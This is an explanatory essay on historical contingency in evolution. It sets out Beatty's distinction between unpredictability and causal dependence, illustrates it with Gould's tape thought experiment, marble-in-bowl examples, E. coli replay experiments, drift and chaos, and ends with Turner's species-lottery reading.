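# Historical contingency: Beatty's two senses and the formal analyses that followed

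## What does it mean to say that history could have gone otherwise?

In the weakest sense of the phrase, an event is historically contingent if it happened but did not have to happen. Biologists and philosophers use the phrase mostly about evolution, where they disagree about whether the living things now on Earth, including people, had to turn out roughly as they did. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, gives the smaller example of Woods Hole, a village on Cape Cod in Massachusetts where two roads are named after University of Chicago biologists. No law of nature required those names, and the village would not exist if the ice sheet whose debris forms the Cape had stopped further north.

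Contingency here is the opposite of physical necessity, meaning whatever the laws of nature guarantee. Logical necessity is stricter, since logical truths would hold even under different laws of nature. Dresow also notes that people who call an outcome contingent usually mean more than "not necessary". They mean that it was unlikely and depended on a series of particular details.

### Gould's tape

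Most of the present debate comes from a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Charles Walcott, who found the fossils in 1909, sorted them into familiar groups. In the 1970s Harry Whittington of Cambridge and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris redescribed them, and many seemed to fit no living group. *Opabinia* had five eyes and a nozzle on the front of its head. *Anomalocaris*, the largest animal of its time, was a predator with a circular jaw. Gould concluded that the range of basic body plans was widest soon after animals first diversified, and that most of those plans then died out.

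Gould asked his readers to suppose that ten out of a hundred anatomical designs survive. If better anatomy determines which ones, the same ten survive every time, but if luck does, any ten might, and there are more than 17 trillion ways of choosing ten from a hundred. Survival by luck, in his sense, still has causes. A lungfish may outlive other fishes when the ponds dry up because of a feature that its ancestors evolved for a different use. The feature explains its survival afterwards, but nobody comparing the fishes in wetter times would have predicted that the lungfish would outlast the others.

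To decide between skill and luck, Gould proposed "replaying life's tape". In this thought experiment, we rewind history to some point, such as the Burgess seas, erase everything that came after, let it run again, and compare the result with what actually happened. If every replay resembles the original, then what happened more or less had to happen. Gould expected the replays to differ radically, each one making sense in retrospect, and he thought almost none would contain anything like human intelligence. He conceded that nobody can run the experiment. Wong, a philosopher who has written on evolutionary contingency, traces the idea to a piece Gould published in 1976, before the book.

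### An identical start or an altered one

Gould described replaying the tape of life in two inconsistent ways. In his preface, the tape plays again "from an identical starting point". Later he invites the reader to "alter any early event, ever so slightly", even one that seemed trivial at the time, and predicts that evolution will then take a radically different course.

If history is replayed from an identical start, the question is whether the same state of the world allows more than one future. If the start is altered, the question is how much a later outcome depends on an early detail. A process can be contingent in one of these senses but not the other. If exact mechanical laws govern a marble falling through a board of pins, the same drop always ends in the same slot, but a tiny shift at the top may send the marble to a different one. By contrast, on the standard understanding of quantum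 mechanics, two radium atoms in exactly the same state can behave differently over the next hour, one decaying and the other not, but slightly nudging either one makes practically no difference to its chance of decaying. If the history of life were like the marble, Gould would be right that altered replays could end differently but wrong that identical ones could.

In his 2017 blog post *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty illustrates the contrast with two films. In *Run Lola Run*, the heroine repeatedly takes the same phone call and starts running from the same spot, but chance encounters give each run a different ending. *It's a Wonderful Life*, from which Gould took his title, looks more like an altered start, since an angel shows George Bailey his home town as it would have been without him. But Beatty thinks it can also be read as a replay from the same start,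 because George's birth itself might or might not have happened.

He thinks that Gould mainly meant the identical start, and the case of *Pikaia* supports him. *Pikaia* is a small Burgess animal that Gould regarded as the first known chordate, a member of the group that includes all vertebrates. An altered replay would go back to the moment when *Pikaia* survived and kill it off. That would show how much depended on its survival, but not whether it survived by luck, which is what Gould cared about. Gould planned to start before the extinctions, with all the Burgess animals still alive, and let the extinctions happen again. But his book also contains the sentence about altering an early event, and the preface mentions "tiny alterations at the outset", so the ambiguity is Gould's own. Beatty had already drawn two senses of contingency from it, unpredictability and causal dependence, in a 2006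 article that shares its title with the post.

### The vocabulary of the debate

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often a copying error, like writing "tablespoon" for "teaspoon" when copying a recipe. Biologists call mutation random in a narrow sense. As Beatty (1995) explains in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, the probability that a mutation occurs does not depend on how useful it would be. A random mutation may still have an ordinary cause.

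Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common. Genetic drift is change in how common a variant is due to chance in who leaves offspring. Drift matters most in small populations, where even a helpful variant may vanish because its few bearers happen to leave no offspring. If history were replayed in the same environment, selection would push in the same direction as before. Chance could enter through mutation, drift, and the catastrophes that Gould stressed, such as asteroid impacts.

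Determinism is a thesis about the world as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it roughly as the claim that, given how things stand at one time, the laws of nature settle everything that happens afterwards. In a line of dominoes, for example, the spacing and the first push settle which ones fall. Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict anything. In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. No finite creature inside the world could do that calculation, and for some systems even a short-range forecast is impossible. So biologists' surprise at how evolution turns out is not evidence against determinism.

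Forecasts fail in such systems because of the initial conditions, the state in which a process starts, such as the speed and angle at which a basketball leaves a player's hand. A process is sensitive to initial conditions when small differences at the start lead to large differences in the outcome. The weather is the usual example. An altered replay tests for this sensitivity. Beatty objects that sensitivity explains how small differences grow but not where they come from. In an identical replay, by contrast, they arise by chance along the way.

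A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If she had left five minutes earlier, she would have caught the bus." Any claim about how the tape would replay is a counterfactual, because nobody can go back to the Cambrian and replay it.

Determinism is a problem for one of Gould's wordings. In *Replaying the Tape of Life*, another blog post, published on Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out that an identical replay is trivial for a determinist, because the same state and the same laws always produce the same history, including human intelligence. He sees a few ways to rescue the experiment. One is to deny determinism and appeal to quantum mechanics, though he doubts that quantum effects have much influence on things the size of asteroids. Another is to change the starting point too slightly for a human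 observer to notice, which amounts to moving to the altered wording. A third is to take "chance" to describe what an observer would find plausible. He imagines a distant civilisation that still sees dinosaurs because the light reaching it left Earth millions of years ago, and asks whether its members would expect anything like human intelligence to follow.

### What a probability is

That last proposal shows that Gould's phrase about a "vanishingly small" chance needs interpreting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers about half a dozen accounts of what a probability is. The three that matter most for history are degree of belief, frequency and single-case propensity.

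Wagenmakers's aliens have degrees of belief. A classic way to measure these is by betting. A person believes something to degree 0.3 if she is equally willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. Her degrees of belief have to fit together. Suppose she gives each of two football teams a 0.3 probability of winning the league, but gives only 0.5 to "one or other of them wins". An opponent can sell her a ticket on each team for 30 cents, buy a ticket on the pair for 50 cents, and keep 10 cents whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Many philosophers conclude that rational degrees of belief must obey the probability calculus. Even so, one person can give the return of intelligence a probability of 0.01 and another 0.99 without either being inconsistent.

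A frequency is the share of cases in which something occurs. Life on Earth has one known history, and intelligence arose in it, so the frequency is one out of one. A coin tossed once and then melted down has the same problem, because its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair it was. Some frequentists therefore use the frequency that *would* emerge if the trials went on forever. This fits Gould's tape rather well, with the chance of intelligence as the share of an endless series of replays in which it appears. But nobody can observe such a frequency, and it is doubtful that there is always a fact about what it would be.

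A frequentist probability also depends on which cases are counted. A man's chance of living to 80 is one number among men in general and another among men who do not smoke, so a frequentist has no single answer for the man himself. Similarly, the share of replays of the tape in which intelligence evolves may differ depending on whether they all start from the same state or from slightly different ones, and in the second case it will depend on how different the states are.

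A single-case propensity is the tendency of a particular physical situation to produce a result on a particular occasion. Karl Popper developed the propensity idea in the 1950s to make sense of statements about individual events in quantum mechanics, such as "this radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years." On a single-case reading, that statement would be true or false even if there were only one radium atom in the universe, so propensities appeal to people who want to assign a chance to an event that happens once. Critics object that nobody can test such claims, and that calling a property a "propensity" doesn't explain what it is. If determinism is true, the present state of the world already settles the outcome, and the propensity is either 1 or 0.

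Frequencies and propensities are objective probabilities, because facts about the world determine them whatever anyone thinks, while degrees of belief belong to people. If a coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is already settled, but a person who has not looked is right to believe in heads to degree one half. The two kinds of probability are linked in that someone who knows that the objective chance of heads on the next toss is one half, and knows nothing else that bears on the result, ought to believe in heads to that degree.

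Gould seems to have meant something objective. Beatty quotes him complaining, in his last big book, about undergraduates who parroted Laplace's view that apparent chance is only ignorance. If Gould did mean something objective, introducing the aliens saves the experiment by changing its question from what evolution could have done to what a spectator could have expected.

### The rival view

Simon Conway Morris, Gould's best-known opponent, is one of the heroes of Gould's book. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, Conway Morris (2022) holds that the evolution of something like a human is inevitable, and that mass extinctions only speed up what would have happened anyway. The University of Cambridge's *Simon Conway Morris*, a notice of the Templeton Prize he won in April 2026, reports his view that intelligence may be a regular product of evolution however often the tape is replayed.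 He argues from convergence, the independent evolution of similar forms in separate lineages. He also thinks that we may be alone in the galaxy, which is compatible with his other views because life might almost never get started and yet tend towards minds wherever it does.

Conway Morris directly contradicts Gould, because both men are talking about anything *like* human intelligence, not *Homo sapiens* in detail. His claim bears most obviously on the altered replay, since he says that without an asteroid much the same creatures would arrive later. Most biologists stand somewhere between the two. Blount (2017) writes in *Replaying Evolution* that biologists have debated how large a part contingency plays, since the chancy and historical character of evolution suggests that it must play some part.

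### Beatty's evolutionary contingency thesis

The philosophical debate began instead with the question of whether biology has laws. Beatty argued in 1995 that any generalisation about living things is either mathematical, physical or chemical (or follows from such generalisations together with initial conditions), or distinctively biological, in which case it describes a contingent outcome of evolution. Since laws are supposed to be more than contingently true, he concluded that there are no laws of biology.

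A standard philosophers' example shows what "more than contingently true" means. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across, and none could be, because the metal would explode long before reaching that size. Presumably no solid sphere of gold is that big either, but nothing in the nature of gold prevents one. Beatty holds that biological generalisations are contingent in the same way as the one about gold. One of his cases is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that oxygen-using organisms use to get energy from food. Chemistry determines how the reactions proceed, given the right enzymes and temperatures, but nearly all such organisms use them as a result of evolution. Some species bypass two of the steps.

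Beatty distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense in which such generalisations are contingent. In the weaker sense, selection can undo what it once made general if conditions change. In the stronger sense, evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, which is close to Gould's identical replay. Beatty argues that this can happen because useful mutations do not arise in the same order every time and because a problem usually has more than one good solution. Darwin's orchids illustrate both reasons. Darwin believed they descended from one species that needed insects to carry its pollen. In different lines, different parts of the flower evolved to attract or trap insects.

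Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that an exception need not make a law false, because the law may simply not apply. The real law might have the form "in such-and-such circumstances, selection will favour this trait". Beatty answers that the circumstances do not determine which trait selection will favour. Warm-blooded animals in colder climates tend to be larger, which slows heat loss, but thicker fur and burrowing do too. His opponents could add the relevant genes, and the whole chemical pathway from gene to trait, to the law's conditions. Beatty allows that this might produce a genuine law, but he sees no reason to call it a biological one, since it would describe a chain of chemical reactions. This reply depends on a distinction between biology and chemistry that he does not draw precisely.

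He conceded that contingency comes in degrees. Nearly all organisms share one genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate DNA into proteins. Francis Crick called it a frozen accident because another code might have worked as well at the start, but any change now would disrupt many proteins at once, and selection would eliminate it.

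## What are Beatty's two senses of contingency?

In "Replaying Life's Tape" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2006), Beatty draws a diagram for each of his two senses of contingency, with A for an ancestral state and O for an outcome. In the first diagram, which he calls the unpredictability version, evolution starts from A and may lead either to O or to a different outcome, O′. In the second, which he calls the causal-dependence version, evolution leads from A to O, and from a different ancestral state, A′, to O′.

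The first diagram corresponds to Gould's replay from an identical start, and the second to his replay from an altered one. For the first, Beatty asks us to imagine indistinguishable ancestors living in indistinguishable environments. If the environment changes, it changes at the same times and in the same ways in every replay. Otherwise, two replays might differ only because one had colder winters and selection responded to them. This condition leaves the question of whether selection alone is enough to determine which forms survive, and Gould thought it was not.

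### The marble and the whale

Beatty uses a marble to show that the causal-dependence sense is not trivial, even though everything depends on earlier events in some way. If you let go of a marble on the inside wall of a bowl, it rolls down, rocks to and fro and stops at the lowest point. It would have stopped there even if it had started on the opposite wall or halfway up. The marble had to start somewhere, and its starting point explains its route but does not affect where it stops. Someone who finds the marble at the bottom therefore can't work out where it came from.

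Derek Turner (2015), in *Historical Contingency and the Explanation of Evolutionary Trends*, credits a nearly identical example to Elliott Sober, a critic of Beatty's argument about laws. Turner treats the smooth bowl as a limiting case. If the floor of the bowl is uneven, the point of release has more effect on where the marble ends up. Even with a smooth bowl, the point of release can matter, since a marble that starts outside the lip ends up on the table.

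Gould held that evolution is not like the smooth bowl, because natural selection can only work on the variants that a lineage produces, and the lineage's ancestry restricts which variants those are. Beatty's example is that neither whales nor fish have legs. Legs would not suit either of them, but whales descend from four-legged animals and fish from ancestors without legs, so selection had different material to work on. Whales still carry a rudimentary pelvis that selection has not removed. An anatomist who found one could infer something about the whale's ancestors, but nobody can infer where the marble started from where it comes to rest.

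How finely one describes the whale's body therefore partly determines whether it depends on ancestry. If the outcome is "no legs", whales and fish reached it from different starting points, so it doesn't depend on a particular ancestry. Beatty's claim is about the exact outcome, which includes the pelvis.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Beatty regards the two senses as compatible and combines them in one definition. A sequence of events is historically contingent if the prior states are "necessary or strongly necessary" for the outcome but insufficient to bring it about. The necessity condition expresses causal dependence, and the insufficiency condition expresses unpredictability. A lottery ticket, for example, is necessary for winning but insufficient, since most people who have one lose. "Strongly necessary" presumably covers cases where the outcome could have come about in some other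 way, but only with difficulty.

Beatty draws a further diagram of evolution in which natural selection in a given environment always produces the same outcome, whether it starts from the same ancestors or from different ones. Contingency in either sense rules out this picture. A biologist who finds that two lineages in the same environment have ended up different has therefore learned that selection does not fully determine outcomes there, but not which sense of contingency is responsible.

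### Four kinds of process

Neither sense implies the other, as a few changes to the bowl show. Suppose a marble starts on either the left or the right side and can end in one of two cups, X and Y.

The plain bowl has only cup X, at the bottom, and the marble always ends there. The start is sufficient for the outcome, and a different start would have made no difference, so the outcome is contingent in neither sense.

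If we add a ridge down the middle, with X at the bottom of the left half and Y at the bottom of the right half, a marble from the left always ends in X and a marble from the right always ends in Y. The outcome depends entirely on where the marble starts, but once it has started only one outcome is possible, so only the causal-dependence sense of contingency applies.

Now suppose the ridge is gone and a device at the bottom knocks the marble into X or Y with equal probability. Radioactive decay triggers the device, so its behaviour is random if anything is. Two marbles that start from exactly the same spot may end in different cups, but the side a marble starts from doesn't affect its chance of ending in either cup. The outcome is therefore contingent only in the unpredictability sense.

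In the final case, the ridge is back and the device is on the left side only. A marble from the left may end in X or Y, while a marble from the right always ends in Y. This fits Beatty's combined definition because a marble that ends in X must have started on the left, but starting there did not guarantee X.

| Process | From the left | From the right | Senses that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bowl | always X | always X | neither |
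| Bowl with a ridge | always X | always Y | causal dependence only |
| Bowl with a random device | X or Y, equally likely | X or Y, equally likely | unpredictability only |
| Ridge, with the device on the left | X or Y, equally likely | always Y | both, for a marble in X |

The last row needs qualification because a marble in Y could have come from either side. The same process can therefore have one outcome that is contingent in both senses and another that isn't, so it is safer to ask whether a particular outcome is contingent than whether a whole process is. The left side still matters to Y in a way, since a marble from the right is twice as likely to end there as one from the left, but a definition in terms of necessary states doesn't capture that difference.

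These cases also explain a mistake that Beatty found in the biological literature. In *Contingency and Determinism in Replicated Adaptive Radiations of Island Lizards* (1998), Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied lizards on four Caribbean islands. They begin with the idea that unique past events have a large influence on later evolution, which is the causal-dependence sense. They then present as a "corollary" that repeated occurrences of an evolutionary event would have radically different results. This does not follow if "repeated occurrences" means replays from the same start in the same environment. In the bowl with a ridge, the starting side fully determines the outcome, so every repetition from the same side ends in the same cup.

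Losos told Beatty in 2004 that he had actually meant that replays from *different* starting conditions would have different outcomes even in similar environments. He said "similar" because real environments are never identical. On that reading, the second sentence stays within the causal-dependence sense and the inference holds. But "similar" is ambiguous here. When two lineages with similar starts end up different, the cause may be the small difference between their starts or later chance events, and it is hard to tell which by comparing wild lizards.

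### Better names

The two senses are easy to confuse because ordinary English uses both. A contingency can be something that may or may not happen, as when people plan for every contingency, but one thing can also be contingent on another, as a job offer may be contingent on good references. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a 2024 study of bacteria, the researchers complain that the two meanings still confuse debates about evolution, and they use the second in their own work.

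Beatty later chose names that distinguish the two senses grammatically. He now calls the first contingency per se, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* (2019). An event is contingent per se if it might not have happened, or might have happened differently, without reference to anything else. In the second sense, an event is contingent *upon* another event, so the speaker must name what it depends on.

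In *Historicity and explanation*, Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) explain these names with a branching diagram of Beatty's. History goes from A to B1, although it could have gone to B2, and then from B1 to C1, although it could have gone to C2. B1 is contingent per se because B2 was a real possibility. C1 is also contingent per se, because C2 could have happened, and it is contingent upon B1, which caused it.

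Beatty had already noticed this link in a footnote to the 2006 article. Mutations may arise in a different order in two populations that started out the same, and this difference may affect what each population can evolve next. In terms of his first two diagrams, the O and O′ of one stage become the A and A′ of the next. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, go further and call the two senses facets of the same thing. They are right that evolution usually shows both, since chance keeps creating the differences on which later evolution depends. But the distinction is still needed, at least to say which sense a given piece of evidence is about, because the bowl with a ridge and the bowl with a random device each show one without the other.

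Turner dislikes the word "unpredictability" for another reason. McConwell and Currie (2017), in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, quote him calling it "infelicitous" because whether something is predictable depends on the limits of human knowledge. He recommends "causal insufficiency" instead. In his 2015 chapter, Turner explains that predictability varies with how much the predictor knows and how much data she can process. He adds that outcomes could be unpredictable in both versions of Gould's replay, for different reasons. Someone who can't see which side of the ridge a marble started on can't predict where it will end up, even though its starting position fully determines the outcome.

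The mismatch also occurs in reverse. If the random device sent 99 marbles out of 100 to X, an observer could predict X and nearly always be right, although the start would still be insufficient for X. The term "causal insufficiency" classifies both examples correctly. McConwell and Currie object less to the older term, but they use it in Turner's sense.

The new name raises the question of what is insufficient. If it is the complete state of the world, the first sense requires determinism to be false. A weaker claim is that the ancestors, the environment and natural selection are together insufficient, which leaves open whether some finer detail settled the outcome. Beatty seems to have meant the weaker claim in 2006, when he denied that the unpredictability version was "tantamount to any mysterious sort of indeterminism", although he has since tied contingency per se to indeterminism. Experiments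 can test only the weaker claim, because no one can make two flasks of bacteria identical down to the last molecule.

### Replaying the tape with bacteria

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale, though Gould thought it impossible to replay the history of life, and Blount and colleagues describe the designs they use. In a parallel replay experiment, several copies of one population evolve under the same conditions, and the experimenters see whether they stay alike. This tests the unpredictability sense, since every copy starts from A. In a historical difference experiment, populations first acquire different histories, in the laboratory or in the wild. They then all evolve in one new environment, and the experimenters see whether the old differences still show. This tests the causal-dependence sense, since the populations enter the new environment as A, A′ and so on. Of 51 laboratory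 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used parallel replays and 14 used historical differences. They chose the studies for variety, so these figures are only a rough guide to the field.

The best-known parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single cell line. Every day the team moves one per cent of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes six to seven generations. Blount explains in a 2017 *American Scientist* essay that the environment never changes and no bacteria arrive from outside, so mutation is the only source of new variation. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples that can start new populations later.

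Blount and colleagues report that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had much higher fitness than their ancestor, grew faster and had larger cells. Many of the same genes had changed in several populations, although rarely through exactly the same mutation. But half of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, and small differences in fitness between populations persisted. The shared starting point was therefore nearly sufficient to determine the broad direction of evolution, but not its details.

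Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, used these bacteria to test both senses at once. They took one clone, a strain grown from a single cell, from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations in glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone, 36 in all, and grew them for 1,000 generations in the same broth with the sugar maltose in place of glucose. The three populations from one clone amount to a parallel replay because they share a start, and the twelve sets of three to a historical difference experiment because each set inherits a different past.

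This arrangement separated the effects of adaptation, chance and history. Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations between the start and the end. Chance is the variation among populations that came from the same clone. History is the variation among the twelve sets beyond what chance within the sets would explain. As an invented example, suppose that average fitness rises from 1.0 to 1.3, which is the effect of adaptation. If three populations from the same clone end at 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32, their small spread is the effect of chance. If one set averages 1.2 and another 1.4, while the populations within each set stay close together, the gap between the sets is the effect of history.

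They measured fitness and cell size. At the start, the twelve clones varied widely in fitness on maltose because they had adapted to glucose in different ways. After 1,000 generations, the populations had reached similar fitness whichever clone they came from, and sister populations had also stayed close to one another. Adaptation had largely overridden both chance and history. History and chance had a much stronger effect on cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness.

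The contrast makes sense if selection makes populations converge, since selection acts strongly on fitness and only weakly on a trait that hardly affects it. Whether evolution was contingent in this experiment therefore depends on the trait. In both senses, it was close to non-contingent for fitness and more contingent for size. The test was also mild, since the clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations, all in identical conditions.

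Blount and colleagues report that later experiments of the same type often found that fitness converged while genetic differences remained, but some found that history mattered more. In one, two closely related strains of a virus that infects bacteria differed markedly in how much further they could adapt. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection becomes less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their environments differed during that time.

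Other researchers have since distinguished two kinds of history. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, a 2022 experiment, they took four natural strains of *E. coli*, whose long separate pasts counted as deep history. They kept an unaltered version of each strain and made three others, each with a different beneficial mutation added, which counted as shallow history. Each of the 16 resulting strains founded three populations in each of four environments, and these 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations. Both kinds of history affected fitness, but only shallow history did so in a predictable pattern. An outcome can therefore depend causally on history even when knowing that history isn't enough to predict its effect.

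A third design, the analytic replay, restarts one population from several points in its own past. Blount and colleagues regard this as the closest match to Gould's thought experiment. Blount and others devised it to explain a surprising result in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Citrate had been in the broth from the beginning. The cause might have been a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this one population for the change.

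To find out, the team revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's frozen record and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in populations founded from generation 20,000 or later. This counts against the explanation that it arose from a single rare mutation, which should have been just as likely in the earlier bacteria. Something in the population's history had made the ability possible, or at least much more likely, and even then most of the replays did not produce it. This comes close to Beatty's combined definition, in which an earlier change is needed for the outcome but does not guarantee it. It also shows why he allowed for states that are only "strongly necessary". Other researchers have since obtained citrate-feeding *E. coli* by a different route, but this took prolonged, intense selection for that ability.

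## What makes an outcome contingent?

An earlier mutation probably prepared that one population of *E. coli* to feed on citrate. Outside the laboratory, mutation is one of several processes that can affect which way evolution goes, and they do not all produce contingency in the same sense.

### Mutation and its order

Two identical populations in identical environments will not get the same mutations at the same time, so their shared starting point is not sufficient to determine what each becomes. This is contingency in the unpredictability sense. How likely the populations are to diverge depends on how many beneficial mutations are possible. In *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, Orr (2005) calculated that if a stretch of DNA can mutate to *n* different beneficial versions, two populations will end up with the same one with an average probability of 2/(*n* + 1). With three possible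 versions, they agree half the time, and with nineteen, one time in ten. A blind choice among nineteen would give agreement about one time in nineteen, so selection roughly doubles the chance of agreement, but the populations still usually diverge.

In his doctoral thesis, *A Study of Evolutionary Contingency*, Wong concludes that mutation is not a strong source of contingency, because physical facts about DNA often bias it towards particular results. For instance, some copying errors are chemically easier than others, so replays of evolution would tend to repeat them. He thinks mass extinctions and some forms of genetic drift are much better candidates. Despite the bias in mutation, Lenski's twelve populations changed the same genes through mostly different mutations.

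The order in which mutations arise can matter as well as which ones arise. Beatty imagines two genes, X and Y, each with an old version, 1, and a new version, 2. Two populations in the same environment start out with every member X1Y1, and either new version would be an improvement there. In one population, X2 happens to arise first and spreads until every member is X2Y1. In the other, Y2 arises first and every member becomes X1Y2.

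Whether the two populations stay different depends on how the genes interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X1Y1 has a fitness of 1.0, that either new version alone raises it to 1.1, and that the two new versions interfere with each other and lower it to 0.9. If an organism in the X2Y1 population acquires Y2, its fitness drops from 1.1 to 0.9, so selection removes a mutation that would have helped its ancestors. In the other population, selection removes X2 for the same reason. Going back to X1Y1 would also lower fitness, so identical selection keeps the two populations different. If the combination had a fitness of 1.2 instead, each population would pick up the mutation it lacked, and both would end at X2Y2. The order of the mutations would then affect only the route, as the marble's starting point does in the smooth bowl.

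Biologists call this kind of interaction epistasis. In sign epistasis, the same mutation helps alongside some genes and harms alongside others. Discover reports on a study of an enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. The researchers suggest that the earliest mutations direct a protein down one of several pathways, and they expect this effect to be strongest under sign epistasis.

The split is contingent in the unpredictability sense, and what each population can become afterwards is contingent upon it. Beatty adds that such differences may accumulate until selection acts on quite different variants in the two lineages.

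### Drift and inherited constraints

The simulations in *Mutational order* separate this process from genetic drift. Populations that began identical and faced identical selection still diverged. Mutational order could matter far more than drift when populations were large or selection was strong, the conditions in which drift is weakest.

Drift alone makes outcomes contingent in the unpredictability sense. In Beatty's computer simulation of a population of 100 without selection, a gene's frequency takes two different courses from the same starting point. If half of the 200 gene copies in such a population are of one version, the next generation draws its copies from these at random and will typically miss an even split by about seven copies. The generation after that starts from the new figure, and so on until one version disappears. A version that starts at one half has an even chance of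 taking over, and one that starts at nine tenths has a nine in ten chance, so the starting frequency affects the odds but doesn't determine which version takes over.

Even so, Beatty does not count drift as part of what Gould meant. He writes that the open-endedness of evolution by natural selection "has nothing to do with sampling error and random drift." Excluding drift makes sense if Gould was arguing against the belief that selection always produces the same result where it dominates. In the mutational-order case, selection operates throughout and the results still differ, whereas drift has the most influence where selection is weakest. But drift clearly fits the definition of the unpredictability sense, and McConwell and Currie point out that Beatty himself wondered whether leaving it out was artificial.

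Inherited constraints on variation, such as those behind the whale's pelvis, make outcomes contingent in the causal-dependence sense. Suppose one ancestor can produce the variants *a*, *b* and *c*, and another only *c* and *d*, in an environment where *b* works best, then *d*, then *c*. In every replay, selection will take the first lineage to *b* and the second to *d*. The outcome depends on the ancestor, but each ancestor has only one possible outcome. Beatty's summary is that random mutation and its order make the future somewhat independent of the past, while constraints make the future depend on it.

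### Chaos

A process is chaotic when it follows an exact rule and is extremely sensitive to initial conditions. Wagner (2012) calls such behaviour only "apparently random" and says it may occur in ecological and neural systems.

The usual small example is the logistic map, a formula for a population that crashes when it becomes overcrowded. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the largest the habitat can hold. Next year's fraction is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is the growth rate, *x* represents the animals available to breed and (1 − *x*) the room left for their young. If *r* is 4 and the population starts at 0.3, it is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 the next year and 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376 the year after. The table compares this population with one that starts at 0.301.

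| Year | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

An ecologist who measured the two populations to the nearest hundredth at the start would have recorded the same number for both. Ten years later, one is at 4 per cent of the maximum and the other at 62 per cent.

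But a population that starts at exactly 0.3 will be at 0.0434 in year ten every time. The starting value is sufficient for the outcome, so chaos yields causal dependence but not contingency in the unpredictability sense, however badly forecasts fail. Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the exact present determines the future, but an approximate present does not determine even an approximate future. Whether a chaotic process can also have objective probabilities is a separate question that depends on determinism.

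The same formula can also behave like the smooth bowl. With a growth rate of 2, a population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.42, 0.4872 and 0.4997, then settles at one half. Populations that start at 0.301 or 0.8 also settle at one half. Sensitivity to initial conditions therefore depends on the particular values in the rule, and calling a system "nonlinear" or "complex" isn't enough to establish it.

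### Asteroids

McConwell and Currie give the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs as an example of an altered replay. If it had been slightly to the left, it would have missed the Earth, mammals would never have diversified as they did, and *Homo sapiens* would never have evolved. If that is right, our existence is contingent upon the impact. Conway Morris would accept that a miss would have delayed the evolution of something like us, but not that it would have prevented it.

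An asteroid impact may also produce contingency in the unpredictability sense, depending on what the starting state includes. If it includes the whole solar system, that state may already have determined the asteroid's course. If it includes only the Earth and its inhabitants, it was not sufficient for what happened, because nothing about it determined whether an asteroid would arrive. Blount and colleagues seem to have this narrower state in mind when they list rare environmental disturbances, along with the order of mutations, among the chance events that make evolution hard to predict.

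In Beatty's own version of the identical replay, environmental changes are the same in every run, so the asteroid always hits and only the set of species that survive it can vary.

### A lottery among species

According to Beatty, Gould thought that the Burgess animals that survived may have been adapted differently from those that died out, but no better, so that all had the same chance of surviving. Turner takes this lottery to be what Gould chiefly meant by contingency. Over long periods, some species die out, some persist and some split into several, which palaeontologists call species sorting. Sorting is unbiased if all species have the same chances, and biased otherwise. Turner describes unbiased sorting as a kind of drift that happens to whole species, in direct reply to Beatty, who had denied that Gould had drift in mind. Turner notes, however, that Beatty also detected something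 like "sampling error at the level of lineages" in Gould's writing.

Turner's evidence is partly biographical. In the early 1970s, Gould and several other palaeontologists met at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole and wrote one of the first computer simulations of large-scale evolution. At each step, chance alone decided whether a species went extinct, split or carried on. The group ran the program many times from the same starting conditions and got a different history on each run. Turner suggests, admitting that he is speculating, that the "tape" of the thought experiment was originally the magnetic tape of a computer.

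On this reading, Gould also need not take a position on determinism. As Turner points out, a run of fair coin tosses is an unbiased process, and nobody thinks that tossing a coin refutes determinism. Small forces may determine how each toss lands, but over many tosses the share of heads still approaches one half.

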